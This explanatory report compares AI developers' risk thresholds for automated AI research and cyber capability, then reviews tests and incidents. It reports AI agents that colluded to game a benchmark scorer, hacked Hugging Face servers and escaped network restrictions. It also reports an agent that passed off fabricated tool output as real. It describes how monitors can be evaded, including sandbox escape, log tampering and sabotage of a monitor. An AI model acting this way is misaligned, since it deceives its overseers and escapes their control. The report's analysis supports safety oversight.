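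The post proposes a halt once METR's time horizon reaches two months, as assessed by an independent body. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This would give OpenAI a definite threshold and an outside judge, but METR can't yet measure a horizon that long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that METR could put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, only at "at least 16 hours", which was near the limit of its tests. Two months of full-time work is about twenty times as long.

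A lower threshold such as Anthropic's gives more warning, but a doubling is harder to distinguish from a lucky year or a large purchase of chips. Anthropic's condition about the cause of the speedup is meant to address this, but it means the company can be uncertain about the cause as well as the size of the speedup.

### A "cross-cutting risk factor" with its own threshold

Google DeepMind calls a model's ability to do AI research a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor", meaning that it could lead to severe harm through misuse, misalignment or structural risks (those that come from how AI changes society rather than from one criminal or one faulty model). The company still keeps two thresholds for this ability, and its choice of safeguards gives a good reason for them.

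Someone with enough computing power who steals a model that can do AI research may be able to build further models with biological, cyber and other dangerous skills, whereas stealing a model with dangerous biological skill adds only a biological threat. Google DeepMind therefore recommends security level 4 for research automation, which is stronger than the level "2+" it recommends for all its misuse domains. A biology team that assessed only a model's biological skill would have no reason to ask for level 4.

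The company stops at level 3 for acceleration because it expects the speedup to come from models built into a whole way of working, so a thief who had only the weights would benefit less. It reserves level 4 for full automation, where it fears that whoever controls the model could soon gain abilities far beyond those in its other thresholds. It says the whole industry would have to adopt level 4. This is reasonable up to a point, since a thief can steal from the least protected company, but it also gives each company an excuse to wait for the others.

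For biological or cyber misuse, Google DeepMind requires approval of the remaining risk only before it releases a model to outsiders. For AI research, it also requires approval before high-risk uses inside the company, and it gives automating AI research as an example. Internal approval matters because a developer's own staff may be the main users of a model that does AI research, and the model could speed up progress for months before any customer saw it.

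Google DeepMind doesn't require this approval for further development of the model, whereas OpenAI must halt development at its Critical level. The difference is smaller than it looks because Google DeepMind's staff would still need approval to use the model to automate research, though they could keep improving the model by ordinary means during the review.

There is also a practical reason to assess AI research automation separately. When Google DeepMind tests for biological or cyber misuse, it has to allow for attackers who try harder than its testers to bring out a model's abilities. It doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use records of its own progress alongside tests. Those records may be better evidence than any test, but outsiders can't check them unless the company gives them access.

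### What the measurements show

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed measurement of how much work AI does. The company introduced it in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no person involved, from identifying the problem to putting the solution into use.

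Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to IT之家. It sorted these tasks into a tree of 542 items, 378 of them in the most detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and reached level 5 in none. Since Claude rated its own contribution, the figures need an outside check. A constant error would distort each month's figures but might leave the trend roughly right. If newer versions of Claude rate more generously than older ones, though, the trend would also be wrong.

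Even a perfect index wouldn't measure the speed of research. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, Claude now does that work instantly, and nothing else changes. Research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. The true speedup could be much larger, because Claude also helps with most of that 74%, or smaller, if people spend the time they save checking Claude's work.

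In the same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Like Anthropic's index, this claim is about who does the work, not how fast the company's models improve.

Staff surveys are a weak substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the survey on how employees used the model, and added that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. The July 2026 threshold covers that case, because a company can double its pace while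 people still do part of the work.

The strongest evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to its researchers and to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, though not with full confidence.

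The unreleased models make it harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument. If the public sees only released models, it may therefore learn about an acceleration later than the developer does.

METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's in September. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report released with the model) gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which doesn't establish a sustained doubling. In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, though she took no part in METR's assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

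The uncertainty is too wide to rule out either position. The lower end of METR's range, 1.3, is well below a doubling. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.6 times the old rate, and chips, staff or other causes explain the rest. Whether that meets Anthropic's condition depends on how strictly the company reads it. The period METR used for comparison may also differ from the "fastest sustained rate" in Anthropic's policy. Still, a company that says it may be about to cross a threshold has little reason to wait for certainty before preparing.

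Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed that analysis too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make checking harder. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

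Publishing evidence of a dangerous speedup could spread the speedup, so giving several outside bodies full access would help more than publishing everything. At present, most developers do their own measurements. In the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. CSET found that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

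### What a speed threshold can tell one domain

If a developer learns that its research has doubled in speed, its biology team still doesn't know how much biological risk has risen. In the example with three teams, the same doubling left two teams late with their protections and one with time to spare. Whether a team was late depended on how far off its danger was and how long its protection took to build, which a measure of research speed doesn't include.

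METR's comparison of progress before and after October 2025 may not show how fast models are improving at biology, because it draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That score could rise quickly because models got better at programming and mathematics, while their help with laboratory work hardly changed. One dangerous skill could also improve much faster than the average. And a developer with weak models could double its pace of progress and still be further from dangerous capabilities than a slower rival with strong models.

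A speed threshold is therefore more useful as a trigger for the teams responsible for other risks than as an estimate of risk. When a developer crosses it, each team should re-estimate when the danger it covers will arrive, test for it sooner, and check whether its safeguards will be ready. Google DeepMind comes close to this, but testing more often when progress speeds up is optional. OpenAI's High level requires better security, which may prevent theft but doesn't give the biology team more time.

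In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that they show their safeguards are good enough before they build anything more powerful. According to Anews, the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal would address the gap between dangerous models and safeguards more directly than a limit on speed would. But perplexity is a general measure, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they know about pathogens.

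OpenAI argues that the limits should apply to the whole industry because it lost ground to competitors when it paused in September. The same problem arises in the example if the developer waits two months for its biology team and an equally fast rival doesn't. A dangerous model then still reaches the public before the protection is ready.

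## Why is offensive cyber skill counted both as a harm and as an enabler?

Offensive cyber skill is counted as a harm because an attack can do damage directly, and as an enabler because it can make other harms possible. When criminals break into a hospital's computers, staff lose access to records and patients may die. A break-in at an AI developer may seem to do nothing at first, but the criminals could steal a model that helps with biological weapons. A safeguard designed for one case may do little about the other.

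### Attacks on businesses and infrastructure

Skilled hackers are scarce, which limits how many attacks criminals can carry out. Suppose a ransomware gang has three good hackers and attacks thirty companies a year. With a model that does the hackers' work, the gang could attack hundreds, even if the attacks are no more sophisticated than before. OpenAI warns that this kind of automation could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

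A stronger model could also carry out attacks that nobody has prepared for. OpenAI considers new methods and unknown flaws the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. Industrial systems are hard to protect quickly because, for instance, the operator of a water plant can't shut it down every time someone finds a flaw in its control software.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, is less worried about direct harm. In his 2025 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he calls cyber misuse relatively low-stakes as long as people can use the model only through the developer's own service. He expects small-scale misuse to come first and somebody to notice it, after which the developer can withdraw the model. This assumes that the first serious attack is small and that the developer has the only copy of the model.

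### Stolen weights

Google DeepMind says that someone who obtains or alters a model's weights may be able to remove any safeguard and so gain access to any of the model's critical capabilities. A single theft can therefore defeat the safeguards against biological, cyber and manipulation misuse, and the developer can't withdraw the stolen copy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model in each of those three domains. There is also a 2% chance that thieves have published the weights, in which case the safeguards stop nobody. On average, 6.9% of attempts get through in each domain (0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 100%). If better hacking tools raise the chance of theft to 6%, that figure rises to 10.7%, even though the refusals and filters are as good as before. A biology team therefore has to care about its company's network security.

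In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic names theft of model weights as a route to catastrophe in its entries for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, and automated research. For known weapons, it recommends that developers across the industry guard against opportunistic theft. For new weapons and automated research, it recommends protection against more capable thieves, with security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels.

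Google DeepMind recommends a lower security level, 2+, for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have limited resources and are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. That may change once they can use a different model to do the hacking. The company says it may adjust its recommended levels as its understanding of the risks changes, and the spread of strong cyber models would be a good reason to do so. But developers can also use those models to find holes in their own security, so theft may not become easier overall.

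### Access to what another attack needs

Some attacks depend on restricted information or equipment. In the earlier example of a biological attack, a cyber intrusion might make the materials easier to obtain.

Offensive cyber skill adds most to the risk in domains where the main obstacle is secrecy or an electronic check. It helps less with building a nuclear weapon, for example, because an intrusion might expose some secrets but can't produce fissile material.

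Developers write much less about this route than about stolen weights. It is also harder to test, because an evaluator would have to know which outside organisations matter to an attack and how well they protect themselves. A developer can't inspect every laboratory and supplier the way it can inspect its own servers.

### A model that gets past its own containment

Developers often train and test models in sandboxes, which are closed environments with limited outside access. A model with enough cyber skill might escape the sandbox or interfere with the system that monitors it, even if no one has stolen the model and no customer is misusing it.

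OpenAI warned of this danger in 2025, when it said that cyber skill combined with long-range autonomy could compromise its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". Tracking a risk requires trustworthy test results and records. If a model can alter the record of its actions, the biology team may read a clean log and wrongly conclude that nothing happened. Mitigating a risk requires controls that still work, such as a monitor that stops the model from ordering dangerous materials.

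The loss of tracking is probably worse. Staff can repair a failed filter if the log shows the failure, but if the log itself is wrong, the teams don't know there is anything to repair and may approve a release based on false evidence.

Autonomy matters here because getting past several layers of protection takes many steps, and some will fail. A model that only answers questions would need a person to carry out those steps. Cyber skill and autonomy make the failure possible, but something must also lead the model to act. It might be misaligned, or an outsider might have taken control of it, which OpenAI includes in the same group of safeguards.

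The phrase "all other risks" is accurate only for the protections that OpenAI runs. If a model disabled the company's monitoring, suppliers would still check suspicious orders and hospitals would still treat patients. Even within OpenAI, the damage depends on how much the protections have in common. The company suggests recording a model's actions in a database that nobody can edit, which could preserve some tracking after other controls failed.

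### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's 2025 thresholds cover both the direct harm and the threat to its own controls:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI fears | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Many more attacks of existing kinds and, with long-range autonomy, a model that gets past OpenAI's controls | Security controls, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
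| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from only a general goal | A catastrophe caused by someone acting alone, through military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |

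At the Critical level, OpenAI lists its own infrastructure alongside military and industrial systems. Unlike an attack on a factory, which would do direct damage, an attack on OpenAI could do most of its damage later, through the models and controls the intruder gained access to.

Stein-Perlman finds the High threshold vague. He objects that it depends on automation, because a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. For example, a model that let one hacker do the work of fifty but still needed instructions at every step might not meet the threshold. He also thinks the Critical threshold sounds extremely high.

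Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI decided that Astra had met the Critical level. The company had released its first model treated as High in February 2026, only about seven months earlier. That is little warning if the High level is supposed to give a developer time to prepare for Critical.

### Protection against misalignment depends on cyber skill

In OpenAI's table of tracked categories, cyber is the only one whose listed safeguards cover a misaligned model during internal use. This makes some sense, because a model that can't break into anything should be easier to contain.

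Stein-Perlman welcomes the attention to internal use, since the 2023 framework had only one sentence on misalignment. But he worries that because protection against misalignment depends on the cyber threshold, it will come too late if OpenAI sets that threshold too high or interprets its vague wording too generously. He would tentatively prefer to require the same protection for internal use of models with High self-improvement ability.

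A model may also do harm from the inside without hacking. Suppose a model is poor at finding security flaws but good at AI research, and employees ask it to improve the program that monitors other models. It already has permission to edit that program, so it could leave a weakness there. OpenAI's research category on undermining safeguards includes this kind of sabotage, but only a High cyber rating clearly triggers the protection.

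Stein-Perlman acknowledges that the text is less clear than the table suggests. The trigger could be broader than a High cyber rating, because OpenAI's potential response to long-range autonomy could extend the requirement to models rated High in any tracked category. It could also be narrower, because OpenAI might require the protection for cyber only when the model also has long-range autonomy.

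Stein-Perlman also doubts that the protection would be strong enough. OpenAI allows several kinds of evidence that a model won't cause harm by itself, and one kind may be enough for a given danger. Some of this evidence comes from watching how the model behaves in tests, but a model working against its developers could behave well almost all the time and take a catastrophic action so rarely that testers might never see it happen.

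This problem gets worse as models' cyber skill improves. Once a model might be able to escape its sandbox, the developer has to rely more on evidence about what the model is inclined to do, which is the evidence Stein-Perlman trusts least.

### Google DeepMind's cyber level

Google DeepMind puts its cyber threshold under misuse. A model reaches "cyber uplift level 1" if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This definition is closer to a measure of risk than OpenAI's, because expected harm depends on who would attack and how well their targets could respond. It also leaves more to judgement, because an outsider can't tell whether expected harm has risen by watching a model work.

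The company recommends security level 2+ for cyber, as it does for its other misuse domains. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a strong cyber model, but expects automated defence and adaptation by society to limit the damage. It therefore thinks stronger security probably isn't worth the loss of innovation. Here the company focuses on what a thief could do to the public with the stolen model, and gives little weight to its use against other AI developers, whose models might have dangerous biological or research skills.

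The classification also affects internal use, for which Google DeepMind doesn't require approval of the remaining misuse risk. The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse the model.

If a model hacked its way out of a test environment, the danger would fall under the framework's other half, on AI research and misalignment. That half covers risky internal uses and includes security against a model that copies out its own weights. But its triggers are stealth, situational awareness and ability in AI research, so a model could reach the cyber threshold without immediately prompting a review of how Google's own staff use it.

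The gap may be small in practice, because a model that was very good at hacking would probably be good at stealth too. The company must still run the right test to find out. OpenAI's table avoids this step by linking cyber skill directly to protection against misalignment, but it leaves out misaligned models whose main strength is not cyber skill.

### Anthropic before and after Claude Mythos Preview

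Anthropic had no cyber threshold before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its May 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it hadn't set a threshold because it didn't yet know what the threshold or the safeguards should be, and because by the time models became that capable, their use in defence might have made stricter protection unnecessary.

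Anthropic planned to consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider giving different users different levels of access. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it set thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but still none for offensive cyber skill.

Two months later, Anthropic had a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working exploits with little human direction. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card, Anthropic gave access only to vetted partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also monitored for misuse with classifiers, programs that look for signs of particular behaviour.

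These measures resemble the tiered access that Anthropic had said it might consider in 2025. A developer can therefore restrict a dangerous model without having crossed a formal threshold. But outsiders don't know what would lead to the same restrictions next time, or what evidence would justify lifting them. Restricted access and misuse monitoring also mainly address customers' behaviour. Anthropic deals with the model's own conduct under the sabotage threshold.

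Anthropic didn't add a cyber threshold in the weeks after the release. The policy changes that Anthropic (2026) lists for April and May don't mention cyber. They concern outside review of its risk reports, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and updates about individual models.

This fits the wider change in Anthropic's approach. *Section 2* of the same online summary explains that Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under its rewritten policy, which puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. An overall assessment can include the effects of cyber skill on every domain, but then a lot depends on when the company publishes it. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic was late with the discussion its policy required for a significantly more capable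 model.

### What changed when OpenAI designated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its framework calls for extra safeguards during development even when the company only forecasts that a model will reach that level.

Under the new controls, OpenAI tested Astra in isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights. It also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could trigger a security response. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model, and to advise outside testers on security.

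By 18 August, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI rebuilt its research environment so that compromising a single task or service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. This reduces the risk of a common-cause failure, because a model would have to defeat more than one barrier.

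In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors first inspected a model's internal activity as it produced each piece of text, then passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. After the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In the worst case, a model might therefore continue for about an hour, which is long for a system that works much faster than a person.

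When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it described two ways in which the model could cause severe cyber harm. A malicious person could use it, or the model could take unauthorised actions itself. The measures from both months address different dangers:

| Date | Measure | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Stronger protection and encryption of the weights | Theft |
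| 7 August | Isolated environments with restricted networks and tools | The model's own conduct |
| 7 August | Monitoring of all agentic uses, including training | The model's own conduct |
| By 18 August | Two-week pause in some training while OpenAI strengthened its systems | The model's own conduct |
| 1 September | More reliable refusals and stricter rules for high-risk accounts | Misuse |
| 1 September | Advanced cyber work limited to a small group of testers, then to defenders in an access programme | Misuse |
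| 1 September | Monitoring in the released product that can stop a task | The model's own conduct |

Most of the August measures concern the model's own conduct, because Astra had no customers yet. A developer that saw cyber skill only as a misuse category could have left much of this work until release.

Astra's protection against misuse had improved but was incomplete. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also monitors accounts across conversations and limits who can use the advanced features.

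To address the model's own conduct, OpenAI relied partly on tests in which Astra was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. Stein-Perlman's doubts about behavioural tests apply to this evidence, but OpenAI added the monitoring as a second layer in case the model's alignment failed.

That monitoring also affects people who have no interest in hacking, because some of the controls that followed from OpenAI's rating of one capability as Critical covered everything the model did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might flag legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might have to review a flagged action before continuing. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task would stop.

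After the designation, OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, and it restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it judged the safeguards good enough for release. This is consistent with the framework if the new controls count as the Critical standard. But the 2025 document describes only the High standard in any detail, so outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the decision against. OpenAI had also expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level first.

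OpenAI later made monitoring depend less on a cyber rating. By October, it monitored all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations of its most advanced models, as well as internal use of Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This partly answers Stein-Perlman's objection, because a model that is good at research but poor at hacking would now be monitored too.

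IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that in September a model in training got past its network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company paused because of what the model had done, without waiting for it to cross another capability threshold.

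## What do tests and incidents show about effects across domains?

Tests suggest that autonomous tool use makes some models a little better at biology, but nobody seems to have measured whether the same change makes them more dangerous in several domains. In the 2026 incidents, a combination of autonomy, cyber skill and misalignment caused damage. The incidents are good evidence that this can happen, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often it does.

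### A test that could demonstrate a multiplier

To show that autonomy multiplies risk, researchers would have to test the same model on the same task with and without autonomous tool use, and repeat the comparison in several domains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model at first only answers a person's questions, and is then allowed to search, run programs and correct its own mistakes. With this autonomy, its success rate triples from 10% to 30% on a harmless stand-in for weapons work and quadruples from 5% to 20% on breaking into a test network, but stays at 12% on persuading people.

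The underlying model has to stay the same, because an agent built on a newer model may do better for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Researchers should also separate the effect of autonomy from that of tools. A model with a search engine may look up the answer, which wouldn't show that working unsupervised helped. They could separate the two by adding a version that has all the tools but needs a person's approval at every step.

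Autonomy might also change how often a model refuses. In the risk formula, better performance raises the success rates, and fewer refusals let more attackers use the model's full abilities. A study that measured only performance or only refusals could miss part of autonomy's effect on risk.

Older tests can't provide this comparison. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), most earlier biology benchmarks graded a model's answer to a single question. Newer ones, such as *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), test agents, but a test of an agent alone can't show how much its autonomy contributed to the result.

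### Agents doing biology and chemistry work

*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) compares a biomedical model, Biomni-R0, with an agent built on it that could search the web, use other tools and work in several steps. Both were given the biology and chemistry questions from a set that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction. The model alone answered 74.6% correctly and the agent 78.5%.

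Many answers changed, although the overall score rose by only about 4 points. The agent correctly answered nearly half the questions that the model had got wrong, or about 12% of the whole set. It must therefore also have failed on questions that the model had answered correctly, about 8% of the set. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts.

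The result is weak evidence about autonomy. The agent typically took only about five steps, and more steps didn't steadily improve its accuracy. Web search alone may explain much of the gain. The published score also combines biology and chemistry, so it can't show whether the effect differed between them.

In a second experiment, Provatas and colleagues tested refusals by giving ten kinds of potentially dangerous request to two scientific agents and three ordinary chatbots. They graded each response from 0 for a refusal to 3 for something resembling a workable process. The agents scored 2 or 3 on all 20 responses. The chatbots scored 0 on 23 of 30 responses and 3 on the other seven.

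The researchers suggest, but did not test, that an agent may be more willing to help because it breaks a dangerous request into smaller tasks that each look harmless. They used the systems through public websites and couldn't see their hidden instructions, so weaker safety rules could also explain the agents' willingness. The two agents and one of the chatbots had also helped draft the prompts, which may have affected the results.

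*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on practical work instead of exam knowledge. The three tasks were designing pieces of DNA that fit together, getting a DNA order past a supplier's safety checks, and programming a laboratory robot. Paid biologists with programming experience had up to five hours for each of the same tasks, and their average scores were 33%, 22% and 20%.

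The paper reports that all the models beat the median biologist on all three tasks. That can't be quite right for the task about safety checks, because three models refused every attempt. On the robot task, where refusals were rare, two models got perfect scores in all ten runs. Some of the biologists' mistakes were programming errors, so the gap isn't necessarily due to knowledge of biology.

The researchers also tried one model's robot programs in a real laboratory, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. A person photographed the equipment for the model, told it where the materials were, and returned error messages until the program ran. The model did better here than in simulation, where it could check its own work but didn't always do so. In the laboratory, the person supplied some of the persistence an autonomous system would need.

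*ABC-Bench* provides good evidence that models can do some steps of biological work. It doesn't test models without tools, so it doesn't measure what autonomy added.

### OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but earlier models were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI thought that several small improvements could together take a model across it.

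The evidence fits the idea that autonomy helps with some biological tasks more than others. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on tasks that didn't need several sources, but did better where it could find and combine information. On ten very difficult questions that depended on a literature search, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually failed, which made an improvement more likely.

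ChatGPT agent's system changed during testing. On two other sets of questions, the agent stopped working through long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after one step of about 15 seconds. Its performance dropped, and it scored below o3. This suggests that the long chains had helped, but SecureBio hadn't planned the change and had selected only ten questions from each set.

The agent was also unreliable. When it couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's real results. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused requests. They found it close to expert level at answering questions and weaker at tasks that required action. Some of its mistakes could have wasted months of a moderately experienced person's work.

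OpenAI's decision is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't measure a multiplier, because ChatGPT agent differed from o3 in its training as well as its tools. OpenAI also judged the agent by the biology threshold and didn't need a separate threshold for autonomy.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Agents still need a person for much laboratory work, so another question is whether AI helps people do that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use AI models, while the other had the internet without them.

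In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. If the groups were about equal in size, those rates correspond to four people and five people, respectively. The trial found no sign that AI help increased completion, but it was too small to rule out a large effect. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10% at the usual level of statistical significance.

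The result is even less relevant to autonomous agents, because the participants had to know what to ask, judge the answers and do the laboratory work by hand. If clumsy handling ruined most attempts, better advice couldn't have helped much. An agent that controls a laboratory robot would avoid some of these obstacles but face others, such as the robot jamming with nobody there to clear it.

Even if AI advice had doubled the participants' success, that would have been evidence only of uplift for novices, not that a model could do the work alone. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

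### Cyber attacks and persuasion

Autonomous agents are better suited to cyber attacks than to laboratory work because they can do every step of an attack on a computer. In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it described as the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, by a group it called GTG-1002. According to a summary by Provatas and colleagues, the attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into carrying out much of the intrusion with limited human involvement.

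This was misuse, since people chose the aim. It shows that attackers can hand much of a real operation to a model, but we don't know what the same group would have achieved without one. The group might have attacked fewer organisations, or hired more hackers and attacked just as many.

Simulated networks allow better control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses one in which an attack takes 32 steps. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and cannot retry would complete the attack about 19% of the time. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it would complete the attack about 92% of the time. Being able to recover from mistakes can therefore matter more than a large increase in skill at any one step.

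These figures are illustrative, not AISI's results. A test on such a network can show how far an autonomous model gets, but isolating the effect of autonomy requires also testing the model with its autonomy restricted. For example, a person could carry out the model's suggestions one at a time, with a limit on how often the model may correct itself.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on hacking puzzles, and that neither could break into a simulated online retailer without being given part of the solution. The agent was therefore below High in cyber, although it was High in biology. OpenAI ran these cyber tests without web browsing, the ability that had helped most in biology, so the results don't show that autonomy helped only with biology.

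A model can persuade someone in a single conversation, with little autonomy. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. These effects are large, but they aren't evidence that autonomy multiplies the risk from persuasion. To test that, researchers would have to compare how persuasive the same model is in ordinary conversation and when it can choose whom to contact and follow up for weeks.

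### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of an unrequested attack began during OpenAI's tests in July 2026. The company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. OpenAI had turned off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the agents' full ability.

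About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal service that supplied their software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files from 8 to 13 July. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group.

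The agents gained access to the internet and found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed. On 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they went from one compromised server process to administrator access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part, and roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

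The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI describes the agents as searching for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and against the rules, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

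The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also changed some private code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The company later shut down the research model and stopped training models derived from it.

The independent investigation makes this account more credible, but it had limits. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. There were so many records that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say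 they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

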